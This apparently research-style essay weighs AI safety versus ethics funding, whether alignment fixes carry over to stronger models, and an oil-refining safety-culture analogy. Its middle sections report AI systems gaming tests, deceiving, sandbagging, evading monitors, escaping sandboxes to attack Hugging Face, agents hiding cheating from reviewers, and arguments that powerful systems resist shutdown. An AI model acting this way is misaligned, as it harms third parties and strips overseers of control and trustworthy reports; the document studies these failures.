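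The totals also include money for work on problems other than extinction. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, after nothing in 2025, and the foundation's programme includes AI's effects on young people. Money counted as safety funding can therefore go to present harms.

No comparable list exists for AI ethics. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable. Universities and public research councils also pay for research on fairness and accountability, often as part of larger grants in computer science, law or sociology. Philanthropists probably spend much more on AI safety than on AI ethics, but nobody can calculate a reliable ratio or say how it has changed.

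*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600, and other staff from 100 to 500. There is also no matching estimate of staff numbers for AI ethics.

### A study that could detect displacement

To tell whether concern about extinction displaces work on present harms, researchers must estimate what would have happened without that concern. One way is to compare similar organisations. Suppose two foundations each spend $10 million a year on present harms, and one of them then opens a programme on extinction risk. Three years later that foundation spends $12 million on present harms, while the other spends $15 million. Both have increased their spending on present harms, but if that spending would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the new programme has reduced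 it by $3 million a year.

A real study would need many foundations, with records covering several years before any of them opened such a programme, to check that their spending had been growing at similar rates. It would also need the applications they rejected, because a foundation that makes fewer grants for audits of hiring software may have lost interest or may have received fewer applications.

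To study the effect on careers, researchers could use the admission records of AI safety fellowships to follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place. The two groups should be much alike. If many of the unsuccessful applicants went on to study fairness, the fellowships were probably drawing people away from it. If they instead went into finance or ordinary software engineering, the fellowships drew very few people away from fairness research.

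Researchers could run an experiment in legislatures to test whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. An advocacy group planning to brief several hundred lawmakers on extinction risk could choose at random whom to brief first. Over the following months, researchers would count the questions, amendments and bills on deepfakes or automated hiring from lawmakers who had been briefed and from those still waiting. Lower counts among the briefed lawmakers would be direct evidence of displacement, while higher counts would support the view that the two concerns reinforce each other.

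## Whether methods that work on present systems carry over to more dangerous ones

Even if concern about extinction takes little away from present problems, funders still have to decide how to divide new money between them. The right division depends heavily on how much of the present work carries over to more dangerous systems. Only experiments and experience can show this, and researchers have had some of both since 2025.

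### Gradual improvement or a single attempt

Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." Developers release a model, find out where it misbehaves and train the next one differently. In his own essay, *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that among early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, one of Anthropic's gamed its tests and two of OpenAI's often deceived people. He still thinks the alignment problem looks increasingly solvable.

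This view depends on having many chances. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, thinks we will have them. He doesn't expect any one new model to be powerful enough to dominate everyone, because models cost so much to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have progressed smoothly so far.

The way developers now build AI has also reassured some people. In 2019, leading researchers debated whether a machine could ever learn human values. The most impressive systems then learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Today's language models start by learning from a huge body of human writing, which gives them a good understanding of what people value. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered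 his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a point after which nobody can correct a failure. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the argument in MIRI's *The Problem*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous.
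2. A powerful system with the wrong goal will resist correction and shutdown.
3. Developers will therefore have to solve these problems on the first attempt that matters, without having practised on weaker systems.
4. Current methods rely on repeated failure and repair, and they change how a system behaves without reliably changing its goals.
5. Therefore a superintelligence built with current methods will probably have the wrong goals, and nobody will be able to fix it.

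MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively, but Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, he compares alignment to a problem in neural network design. For decades, researchers used a complicated function that made networks with many layers hard to train. They eventually switched to a very simple one, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and it worked much better. Alignment may have an equally simple solution, but Yudkowsky expects people to make the first critical attempt before they find it.

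The two sides agree on a good deal. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he titled his essay on the subject *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to study present failures. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that there is enough unexplained behaviour in existing models to occupy researchers for decades. They object to building stronger models in order to have more to study.

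Leike disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the first system that could overpower people. His approach works if that system fails in much the same ways as earlier systems, or if people can still repair it when it fails differently. Yudkowsky and Soares expect new kinds of failure and no chance to repair them.

Suppose a safeguard has worked on ten models in a row. A standard rule for such cases puts the chance that it will work on the eleventh at 11 in 12, or about 92 percent, assuming the eleventh resembles the first ten in every way that matters. If the eleventh is the first that can tell when people are watching, the ten successes are much weaker evidence that the safeguard will work on it.

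Critics of MIRI question its confidence more than its reasoning. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI might take over but rejects Yudkowsky's claim that this is more than 98 percent likely. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book concludes that they haven't settled how hard alignment is, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

### When the first serious failure is fatal

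Alignment might turn out to be an ordinary engineering problem. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely shared chart of how hard alignment might be, which uses the steam engine to represent one of the easier possibilities. Engineers solved the steam engine's problems, but they did it by building many engines that worked badly.

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and other inventors spent decades improving it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Seventy years of work on pumps had taught engineers a lot about boilers but nothing about brakes, because pumps don't move from place to place. Brakes are not a hard problem, so Cugnot's mistake was easy to fix once someone had made it. It would still have been a disaster if the first crash had killed everyone who might have fixed it.

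A natural reply is that AI developers train many models of gradually increasing ability, rather than jumping from pumps to vehicles, so the first superintelligence will probably look like a larger version of something they already know. A new failure may appear at any step, but isn't necessarily likely at each one. This is a good reason to think that earlier success counts for something. However, a small increase in ability can still greatly change what a system can do, just as a slightly better lock-picker may be the first to open the safe.

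The risk of a serious failure also accumulates with each new generation of models. If each generation's safeguards have a 90 percent chance of preventing one, the chance of getting through five generations without one is only about 59 percent (0.9⁵). That is tolerable if people can recover from each failure and use it to improve the next safeguards, but 90 percent is far too low if the first failure is fatal. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell has said that companies would have to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

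### Fixes that worked on larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on whether methods carry over. The experiment used AI agents to look for ways to correct ten failures in small language models, including flattery, deception, test-gaming, power-seeking and social bias. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each failure. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

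The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model answers honestly 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and his colleagues combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root of the product. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easy tests.

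They then checked whether the fixes worked in new settings. For each failure, they had kept one test hidden from the agents. For prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, the agents worked with text-based tests, while the hidden test gave the model tools to use. The best method for each of the ten failures improved the model's score on the hidden test. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also ran conversations in which another AI model invented new situations to provoke each failure, and the trained models did better in almost all of them.

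Fixes based on a single test did not generalise. An engineer who trains a chatbot until it passes one flattery test may therefore have taught it little beyond how to pass that test. Using several different tests is more likely to change its general behaviour.

The study also collected 30 proposed fixes from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each one. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is more informative, because at about $4 an hour for an agent, compared with $150 for a human researcher, developers could afford to look for new fixes each time they built a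 new model.

In a smaller experiment, a slightly weaker model helped align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is close to what Leike hopes developers can do with each new generation, although the two models were almost equally capable.

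None of this tests what happens when a system can outwit the people checking it. The study used five small models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so even the largest model in the transfer test can't have had more than about 33 billion. Making a model a few times larger doesn't make it capable of escaping control. Chen and his colleagues also don't know whether the fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers train their most capable agents.

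All ten fixes also made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The study's check on general ability would usually have missed a drop of less than about 11 points. Reviewers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a luckier score, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but a more capable agent might hide it better.

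Work on one failure may also protect against others. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that had learned to game its tests went on to misbehave more broadly, and that certain changes to its training reduced the broader misbehavior. If this also holds for stronger models, work on test-gaming would help prevent failures that nobody has tested for. The result is also a warning that a developer who tolerates a little cheating may end up with a model that is less trustworthy in general.

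### Tests and monitors that stop working

A fix that works on present models can carry over to more dangerous ones without anyone being able to confirm it. Developers judge a model mainly by testing it and by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Both checks have become less reliable as models have improved.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported with OpenAI that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one training run. If a model misbehaved in 10 percent of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but never when it recognised a test, the same rise would lower its measured rate of misbehaviour from 9.8 percent to 7.9 percent, even though its behaviour in real use hadn't changed. Models don't necessarily behave better when they recognise a test, so the real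 effect may be smaller. But a developer who sees a better score still has to work out how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from the model recognising more tests.

A year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to underperform on tests without being caught, it succeeded. It could sometimes carry out sabotage on request without alerting the company's monitors.

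These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and the company found no sign that the model hides secret messages in ordinary text. Still, the two findings are hard to separate, because the system that raised the flags may have relied partly on Astra's chain of thought. If it did, some of the fall in flags could have come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning while misbehaving just as often. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to check a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

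Design choices could make a model's reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so more of the work can take place before the model writes anything down. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

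Whether a method carries over can depend on how companies build and train later models. Reading a model's chain of thought is a useful safeguard as long as companies keep building models that reason in readable text, and they may stop if another design is cheaper or faster. MIRI also warns that if developers punish a model in training whenever its written reasoning looks dangerous, it may learn to leave that reasoning out of its text while still acting on it.

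### What the 2026 incidents showed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test in which OpenAI asked its agents to find security flaws in software and use them to retrieve a secret code. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions.

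Investigators from METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, reconstructed what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the secret codes, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found each code in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so attacking another company did not improve the agents' scores.

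Anthropic also had smaller incidents. A configuration mistake had left several of its security exercises connected to the internet, and Claude models broke into real systems in four cases. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It had seen milder forms of both in earlier models. It found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise.

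People who expect gradual improvement can find support in these events. Test-gaming is one of the oldest known failures of AI. About ten years ago, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets without ever finishing the race. Researchers who studied such behaviour were working on the right problem. Existing safeguards might also have prevented much of the damage if OpenAI had used them. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to break into computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. People were also able to recover from the failure. OpenAI stopped the agents, studied what they had done and began training its models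 to give up safely when a task is impossible.

However, OpenAI ran these checks afterwards, when it knew what to look for. People who expect a single attempt can point out that the company had already invested heavily in finding and removing test-gaming. Yet elaborate forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced them. The same failure that once sent a boat round in circles had now led to an attack on a real company, because the agents were much more capable.

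Anthropic's experience is also awkward for the optimists. Its checks before release did not show how serious the problem was. Later tests on the records found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the worst incident, because the model's flawed written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation.

There has been some progress since. When Anthropic recreated part of that incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a seriously harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. But the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if the systems had been real.

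### Improvement that falls behind

A method that carries over to more dangerous systems may still not be enough. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it four times as many tasks, there will be twice as many incidents. Each incident may also do more damage, because a more capable agent can break into more places. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes.

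The pace may get harder to match. According to an essay published by OpenAI, the next few years should bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones, with AI systems doing more and more of the work of developing their successors. Automated safety research could also speed up the search for fixes, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether it can keep alignment from falling behind. But Chen and his colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, and that fixes for some failures may take much longer to check. Those failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, as happened in the security tests. Abilities such as programming are easier to measure, so they may improve faster.

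### What is most likely to carry over

There is good reason to expect test-gaming in the next generation of AI systems, since it has persisted from simple game-playing programs to the most capable agents. It may also encourage other kinds of misbehaviour. This makes a strong case that work on the problem will still matter, but particular fixes have a weaker record of carrying over, as OpenAI's experience shows.

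Ways of finding and checking fixes should last longer than the fixes. A developer can work with several different tests, keep one back to check the result, and then try the result on a larger model. This procedure can be reused even if this year's best training method is useless next year. But it only works for failures that people know about and can measure, and it can't help with one that first appears in a system too powerful to correct.

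Isolating agents and limiting what they can reach is useful whatever their goals are. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. But OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated computers through previously unknown security flaws, so this protection weakens as agents get better at hacking. The practice of isolating agents will carry over to more dangerous systems better than any particular barrier will.

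Reading a model's chain of thought is valuable now, but there is less reason to expect it to work on more dangerous systems, because models are already getting better at controlling what they write there. The case is weakest for training that removes one unwanted behaviour without anyone understanding its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares note that nobody yet knows exactly why Microsoft's Sydney threatened its users. Such a fix may work for years and then fail in a stronger system, which is the false security Critch and Krueger warned about.

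A fairly simple study could change this ranking. Researchers would choose a fix for test-gaming, publish it and leave it unchanged while a developer trained its next two or three generations of models with all the usual reinforcement learning. Outside testers would then measure how often each generation cheated with and without the fix, on long tasks that the models couldn't distinguish from real work. If the fix cut cheating by about 80 percent in every generation, there would be much more reason to trust particular methods, at least for models that people can still check. If the reduction fell from 80 percent to 50 and then to 10, the case for gradual improvement would depend on finding new fixes faster than the old ones stopped working.

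A model could provide evidence for the single-attempt view if it did well on every test, no weaker related model was known to have the same fault, and it then evaded its monitors without being asked to. Astra, however, evaded its monitors mostly when instructed to, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a fault that researchers had known about for years.

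## The oil-refining analogy and the early petroleum industry

A fix for one chatbot may fail on the next model, but a company that has learned to take small dangers seriously might go on to take larger ones seriously too. The oil-refining analogy relies on this hope. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Early oil refining had visible, local dangers, such as fires and exploding lamps.
2. If refiners had taken these dangers seriously from the start, they would have built a strong safety culture.
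3. That culture would have grown along with the industry.
4. A more careful industry would have done less damage to the environment later.
5. AI is now at the stage that refining had reached then.
6. Therefore, serious work on present alignment problems will help to prevent much larger harm.

A safety culture consists of the shared habits, incentives and lines of authority that determine how an organisation treats hazards. A refinery has a strong safety culture if a worker can shut down a leaking still without persuading a manager whose bonus depends on output.

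The second premise assumes that early refiners neglected the immediate dangers of their work. Historical records can test that assumption. They can also give some evidence on the third premise, because if refiners did become careful about one danger, the records may show whether they became careful about others.

### Where the argument comes from

The analogy has no identified author, but several published arguments resemble parts of it. The closest is in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which points out that the designers of many early Internet protocols gave little thought to security, and that everyone who uses the Internet still suffers the consequences. The paper recommends building safety in early, partly because adding it late in a system's development costs more, and partly because a field's first researchers set precedents for later ones.

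An engineer who worked in refining and chemicals applies that experience to AI in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). Reliability engineers investigate accidents and near misses, estimate how likely equipment is to fail, and plan its maintenance over many years. The engineer says this discipline has been central to manufacturing since the aftermath of the Second World War. The first American oil boom began in 1859, so the industry had already been refining oil for more than 80 years.

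Some AI researchers doubt that everyday safety work leads to work on larger risks. In a February 2022 interview, the computer scientist David Duvenaud said that people were deliberately conflating AI safety with problems like making a robot nanny that won't hurt a child (Gates, 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*). He worried about a big AI safety institute turning out to be all about self-driving cars, although he didn't think this would be a terrible outcome. In the analogy, work on the robot nanny is a first step, but Duvenaud feared that it would replace work on stranger questions that society rarely pays anyone to study.

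Michael Littman, another computer scientist, raised a different doubt in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). He thought learning to specify better what people want from a machine was a great research problem and already useful. But he didn't expect it to reduce the long-term risk, because nobody knew what human-level AI would look like. A refiner in 1865 was in a similar position. He could see that his stills might catch fire, but he couldn't have known that motorists would one day burn his waste gasoline with lead added.

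### Lamps that exploded

Edwin Drake struck oil at Titusville, Pennsylvania, in August 1859. Early demand was mostly for kerosene, which people burned in lamps. Refiners made it by heating crude oil in a still and collecting the vapours as they condensed. The lightest liquids, naphtha and gasoline, came off first, then kerosene, and then heavier oils.

Naphtha gives off flammable vapour even in a cool room. If a refiner left some in the kerosene, vapour could collect above the oil in a lamp, mix with air and explode when the flame reached it. The burning oil then spread over whoever was holding the lamp. Most victims were ordinary households, which couldn't tell good oil from bad by looking at it.

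Refiners and dealers had a strong reason to leave the naphtha in the kerosene, or add more, because few people wanted to buy it separately. Suppose kerosene sold for 20 cents a gallon and naphtha for 4 cents. A dealer who replaced a tenth of a 42-gallon barrel of kerosene with naphtha would save about 67 cents and put the customer in danger.

Chemists could detect the fraud by measuring the oil's flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour ignites for a moment. The fire point, at which the oil keeps burning, is higher. To find the flash point, they slowly warmed a sample and passed a small flame over it. A few per cent of naphtha lowers the flash point sharply, so oil that flashes in a warm room is unfit for a lamp.

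The choice between the two measurements mattered because an oil might not keep burning until it reached 110°F (43°C) but still give off explosive vapour at 90°F, a temperature that the oil in a lamp could reach on a hot evening. A seller could therefore truthfully say that an oil met a fire-point standard even though it could still explode.

### British limits and how officials measured them

People in Britain feared petroleum before they had much of it. The captain of the *Elizabeth Watts*, which carried the first full cargo of American oil to London in the winter of 1861–62, had trouble finding a crew because sailors feared the ship would blow up. Parliament passed the first Petroleum Act in 1862. It covered oil that gave off flammable vapour below 100°F (38°C), and required a licence to keep more than 40 gallons of it within 50 yards of a house or warehouse. Parliament was concerned with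 people who lived or owned goods near stored oil as much as with those who bought lamp oil.

The 1862 Act set a temperature but no method for measuring it. In 1868 Parliament added a test and required sellers to put a warning label on oil that failed it, and in 1871 it extended the controls. Inspectors heated the sample in an open cup, so draughts could carry the vapour away and two inspectors could get different results from the same oil.

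Frederick Abel, a government chemist, designed a covered cup that trapped the vapour, so that it ignited at a lower temperature. Parliament set the new limit at 73°F (23°C) in 1879. Officials regarded this as roughly equal to 100°F in the open cup, so the law was hardly any stricter despite the better instrument.

Oil that flashed above 73°F escaped most of the controls, so importers had little reason to sell anything much safer. Lamp accidents continued, and in 1898 a parliamentary committee recommended raising the limit to 100°F, as measured in Abel's covered cup. Importers of cheap oil opposed the change, and Parliament didn't adopt it. The limit was still 73°F when Parliament consolidated the petroleum laws in 1928.

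### A federal limit that the Supreme Court struck down

The United States Congress tried a national rule in March 1867. Section 29 of a revenue act made it a crime to mix naphtha with lamp oil for sale, or to sell petroleum for lamps if it caught fire below 110°F. Prosecutors charged a man named Dewitt with selling such oil in Detroit.

The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Dewitt* in the term that began in December 1869. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, but Dewitt's sale took place inside Michigan. The government argued that the ban helped it collect taxes on other lamp oils, since people who couldn't buy the dangerous mixture would buy the taxed products. Chief Justice Salmon Chase found that connection too remote. He held that Congress could impose such a rule only in places it governed directly, such as the District of Columbia.

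The Supreme Court struck down the first national safety standard for American lamp oil because Congress lacked the authority to pass it. The Court didn't have to decide whether the oil was safe, and its ruling left regulation to the states. Many states appointed inspectors, but they chose different limits and tests, so a refiner could sell oil in one state that would be illegal in the next.

Some sellers resisted the state laws as well. Kentucky required lamp oil to withstand 130°F (54°C), and an inspector there marked casks of a patented product called Aurora Oil as unsafe. The seller claimed that a federal patent gave her the right to sell it anywhere. In *Patterson v. Kentucky*, decided in its 1878 term, the Supreme Court ruled that the patent kept other people from making the oil but didn't exempt it from state safety laws.

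In both countries, lawmakers acted within about eight years of Drake's discovery. The danger was easy to understand because an exploding lamp injured someone at once, everybody knew the cause, and an inspector could test the oil left in the barrel.

### Uniform quality as a selling point

Buyers also pushed refiners towards safer oil. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870 and chose the name to suggest that every barrel would be equally dependable. This promise was valuable because a bad batch could burn down a customer's house. A small dealer who sold adulterated oil could move to another town, but a company with a national brand would lose sales everywhere if people stopped trusting its oil.

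Standard Oil refined about a tenth of American oil when it began and about nine-tenths by 1880. It owed much of this growth to secret discounts from railways and to buying its rivals or driving them out of business, so its success doesn't show that customers rewarded safety above everything else. But its size gave it more to lose from a reputation for dangerous oil, and it had the chemists and equipment to make the same product consistently.

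This gives the analogy some support. A company found it could profit from controlling a hazard, and it spread its methods across most of an industry within ten years. However, customers were paying for a quality that affected them, and they had no similar reason to pay more for kerosene from a refinery that kept its waste out of a distant river.

An anonymous computational neuroscientist described a similar problem in AI in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), another of Vael Gates's conversations with AI researchers. Companies can make a lot of money from small improvements over their competitors, so they pay researchers to produce them, and much less effort goes into understanding how the systems work. The neuroscientist expected this neglect to become a problem once progress stalled.

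### Fires, insurers and the Suez Canal

Workers at wells and refineries faced the worst fires. In April 1861 a well near Oil Creek, Pennsylvania, began to gush oil and gas, which ignited and killed 19 people, including the owner, Henry Rouse. Refineries boiled flammable liquids over open fires and stored the products close by. In July 1900 lightning set fire to Standard Oil's large refinery at Bayonne, New Jersey, and it burned for three days.

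A refiner whose works burned down lost his own money, so he had a reason to be careful even if he cared little about his workers. Companies spaced their tanks apart and built earth banks around them to contain spills. These measures also protected workers, but mainly from accidents that destroyed equipment too. A worker who breathed harmful fumes for ten years cost his employer much less than a burnt tank did. The first lasting state laws that made American employers compensate injured workers without a lawsuit over who was at fault came only in 1911.

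Fire insurers gave people who stored oil, including shopkeepers who had never read a chemist's report, a good reason to check what was in their barrels. In 1886 New York adopted a standard insurance policy, which other states copied. Unless the insurer agreed otherwise in writing, a policyholder lost his cover if he kept gasoline, naphtha or any petroleum product more flammable than standard kerosene on the premises. He could keep up to five barrels of kerosene for lamps and for sale.

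The owners of the Suez Canal had even more power over oil companies, because they could turn a ship away. A burning tanker might have closed the canal to everyone. The London merchant Marcus Samuel wanted to send Russian kerosene to Asia through the canal, so he had ships designed to meet the canal company's safety requirements, with tanks that allowed the oil to expand in the heat. In 1892 his *Murex* became the first oil tanker to pass through the canal. Samuel built in safety before any disaster had occurred, as the analogy recommends, but he did so because the canal company controlled the only short route to his market.

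Fear of explosions also slowed some inventions. Around 1910 William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, found that he could get far more gasoline from crude oil by heating heavy oil under pressure. According to Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize*, the directors in New York refused to pay for the new stills, and one complained that Burton would blow the whole state of Indiana into Lake Michigan. After the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the Indiana company no longer needed New York's permission and went ahead.

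### Gasoline in the rivers

Before cars became common, refiners had more gasoline than they could sell. Rockefeller recalled late in life that his company burned it as fuel in its stills, while huge quantities from the industry ran into creeks and rivers and soaked the ground. In Cleveland, where Standard Oil began, the Cuyahoga River caught fire repeatedly from the 1860s on, and a fire in 1912 killed five men.

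The same companies that removed gasoline from lamp oil because it might kill a customer could pour it into a river, even though it might kill other people there. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. The refiner and the buyer of kerosene both gained from cheap disposal, at the expense of people downstream.

Their complaints achieved little. Refineries crowded the banks of Newtown Creek, between Brooklyn and Queens. The smell became so bad that in 1891 local residents formed a "Smelling Committee" and travelled up the creek by boat to find its source. A householder could sue a refinery for nuisance, but with a dozen refineries on one creek, it was hard to prove whose waste had done the damage.

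In June 1892 a flood on Oil Creek broke open tanks and spread oil over the water. The oil caught fire, and the fire and flood together killed scores of people in Titusville and Oil City. Most of the victims had no say in how the companies stored the oil.

Demand for car fuel did more than any law to stop refiners from throwing gasoline away. By about 1910 Americans were buying more gasoline than kerosene, and it had become refiners' most valuable product. Standard Oil had already found buyers for many other leftovers, including wax and lubricants. These changes reduced waste, but refiners made them for profit rather than to protect rivers.

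Hugh Gorman's *Redefining Efficiency*, a history of pollution control in the American oil industry, describes how engineers came to treat escaping oil as lost product and expected pollution to fall as they became more efficient. An example with invented numbers shows why greater efficiency may not be enough. Suppose a refinery loses 1,000 barrels of oil a year to a river, worth $1 each. Equipment that catches the first 500 barrels costs $300 a year, so the refiner installs it and gains $200. Catching another 400 barrels would cost $600 and save only $400, so he doesn't catch them. If those 400 barrels do $1,000 worth of damage to a fishery downstream, his decision saves the refinery $200 but leaves everyone together $800 worse off.

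### Technical standards and the Oil Pollution Act

Oil companies founded the American Petroleum Institute (API) in 1919, after working together to supply fuel during the First World War. During the war they had tried to share scarce drilling equipment, but one company's pipes often didn't fit another's. In 1924 the API published its first equipment standards, which made pipes and threads interchangeable. This saved money and reduced delays.

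Standard parts can also make work safer, since a pipe that fits properly is less likely to leak. But safety was a side effect, and the companies agreed readily because each of them gained from having common standards. The API's standards are good evidence that rival companies could cooperate on detailed technical rules by the 1920s, but much weaker evidence that they would do so to protect outsiders.

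After the First World War, more ships burned oil and more tankers carried it, and crews often pumped oily water into the sea. The oil fouled beaches, killed seabirds, spoiled oyster beds and created a fire risk in harbours. In 1922, officials from coastal towns and resorts helped to form the National Coast Anti-Pollution League, which campaigned for a federal law. The victims now included hotel owners, fishermen and owners of waterfront property, who were organised and could point to lost income.

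Some early bills covered refineries and other plants on land as well as ships. The oil industry fought this, and Congress left the land plants out. The Oil Pollution Act of June 1924 forbade ships to discharge oil in coastal waters, except in emergencies and unavoidable accidents. It didn't apply to oil from refinery drains or to ships on inland rivers. Violators faced a fine of up to $2,500, up to a year in prison, or both.

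In *Letting the Grandchildren Do It*, the historian Joseph Pratt argues that as America came to depend on oil, it had no institutions strong enough to plan for the environmental effects, and the industry heavily influenced the rules that did emerge. Refiners did begin to work on their waste water, and by about 1930 the API was preparing a manual on it, some 70 years after refiners had started putting oil into rivers. By comparison, Britain restricted the storage of dangerous oil within three years of Drake's well.

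### Leaded petrol

Companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s even though experts had already pointed out the danger. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which is when some of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Alcohol also reduced knocking, but an oil or car company could not patent it. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive.

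In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and have convulsions. Five died and more than 30 others fell ill. Workers had also died at other plants, but Bayway was close to New York and the newspapers reported the deaths there in detail. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, suspended sales, and the Surgeon General, the head of the federal Public Health Service, called a conference.

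David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz reconstruct the debate in *A "Gift of God"?*. The title comes from a phrase Frank Howard of Ethyl used at the conference to defend the additive. Howard argued that the country needed it to make its oil go further, and that giving it up because of fears would be wrong. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, worried less about factory workers than about everyone who breathed the exhaust. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost all petrol would contain lead before the public or the government noticed.

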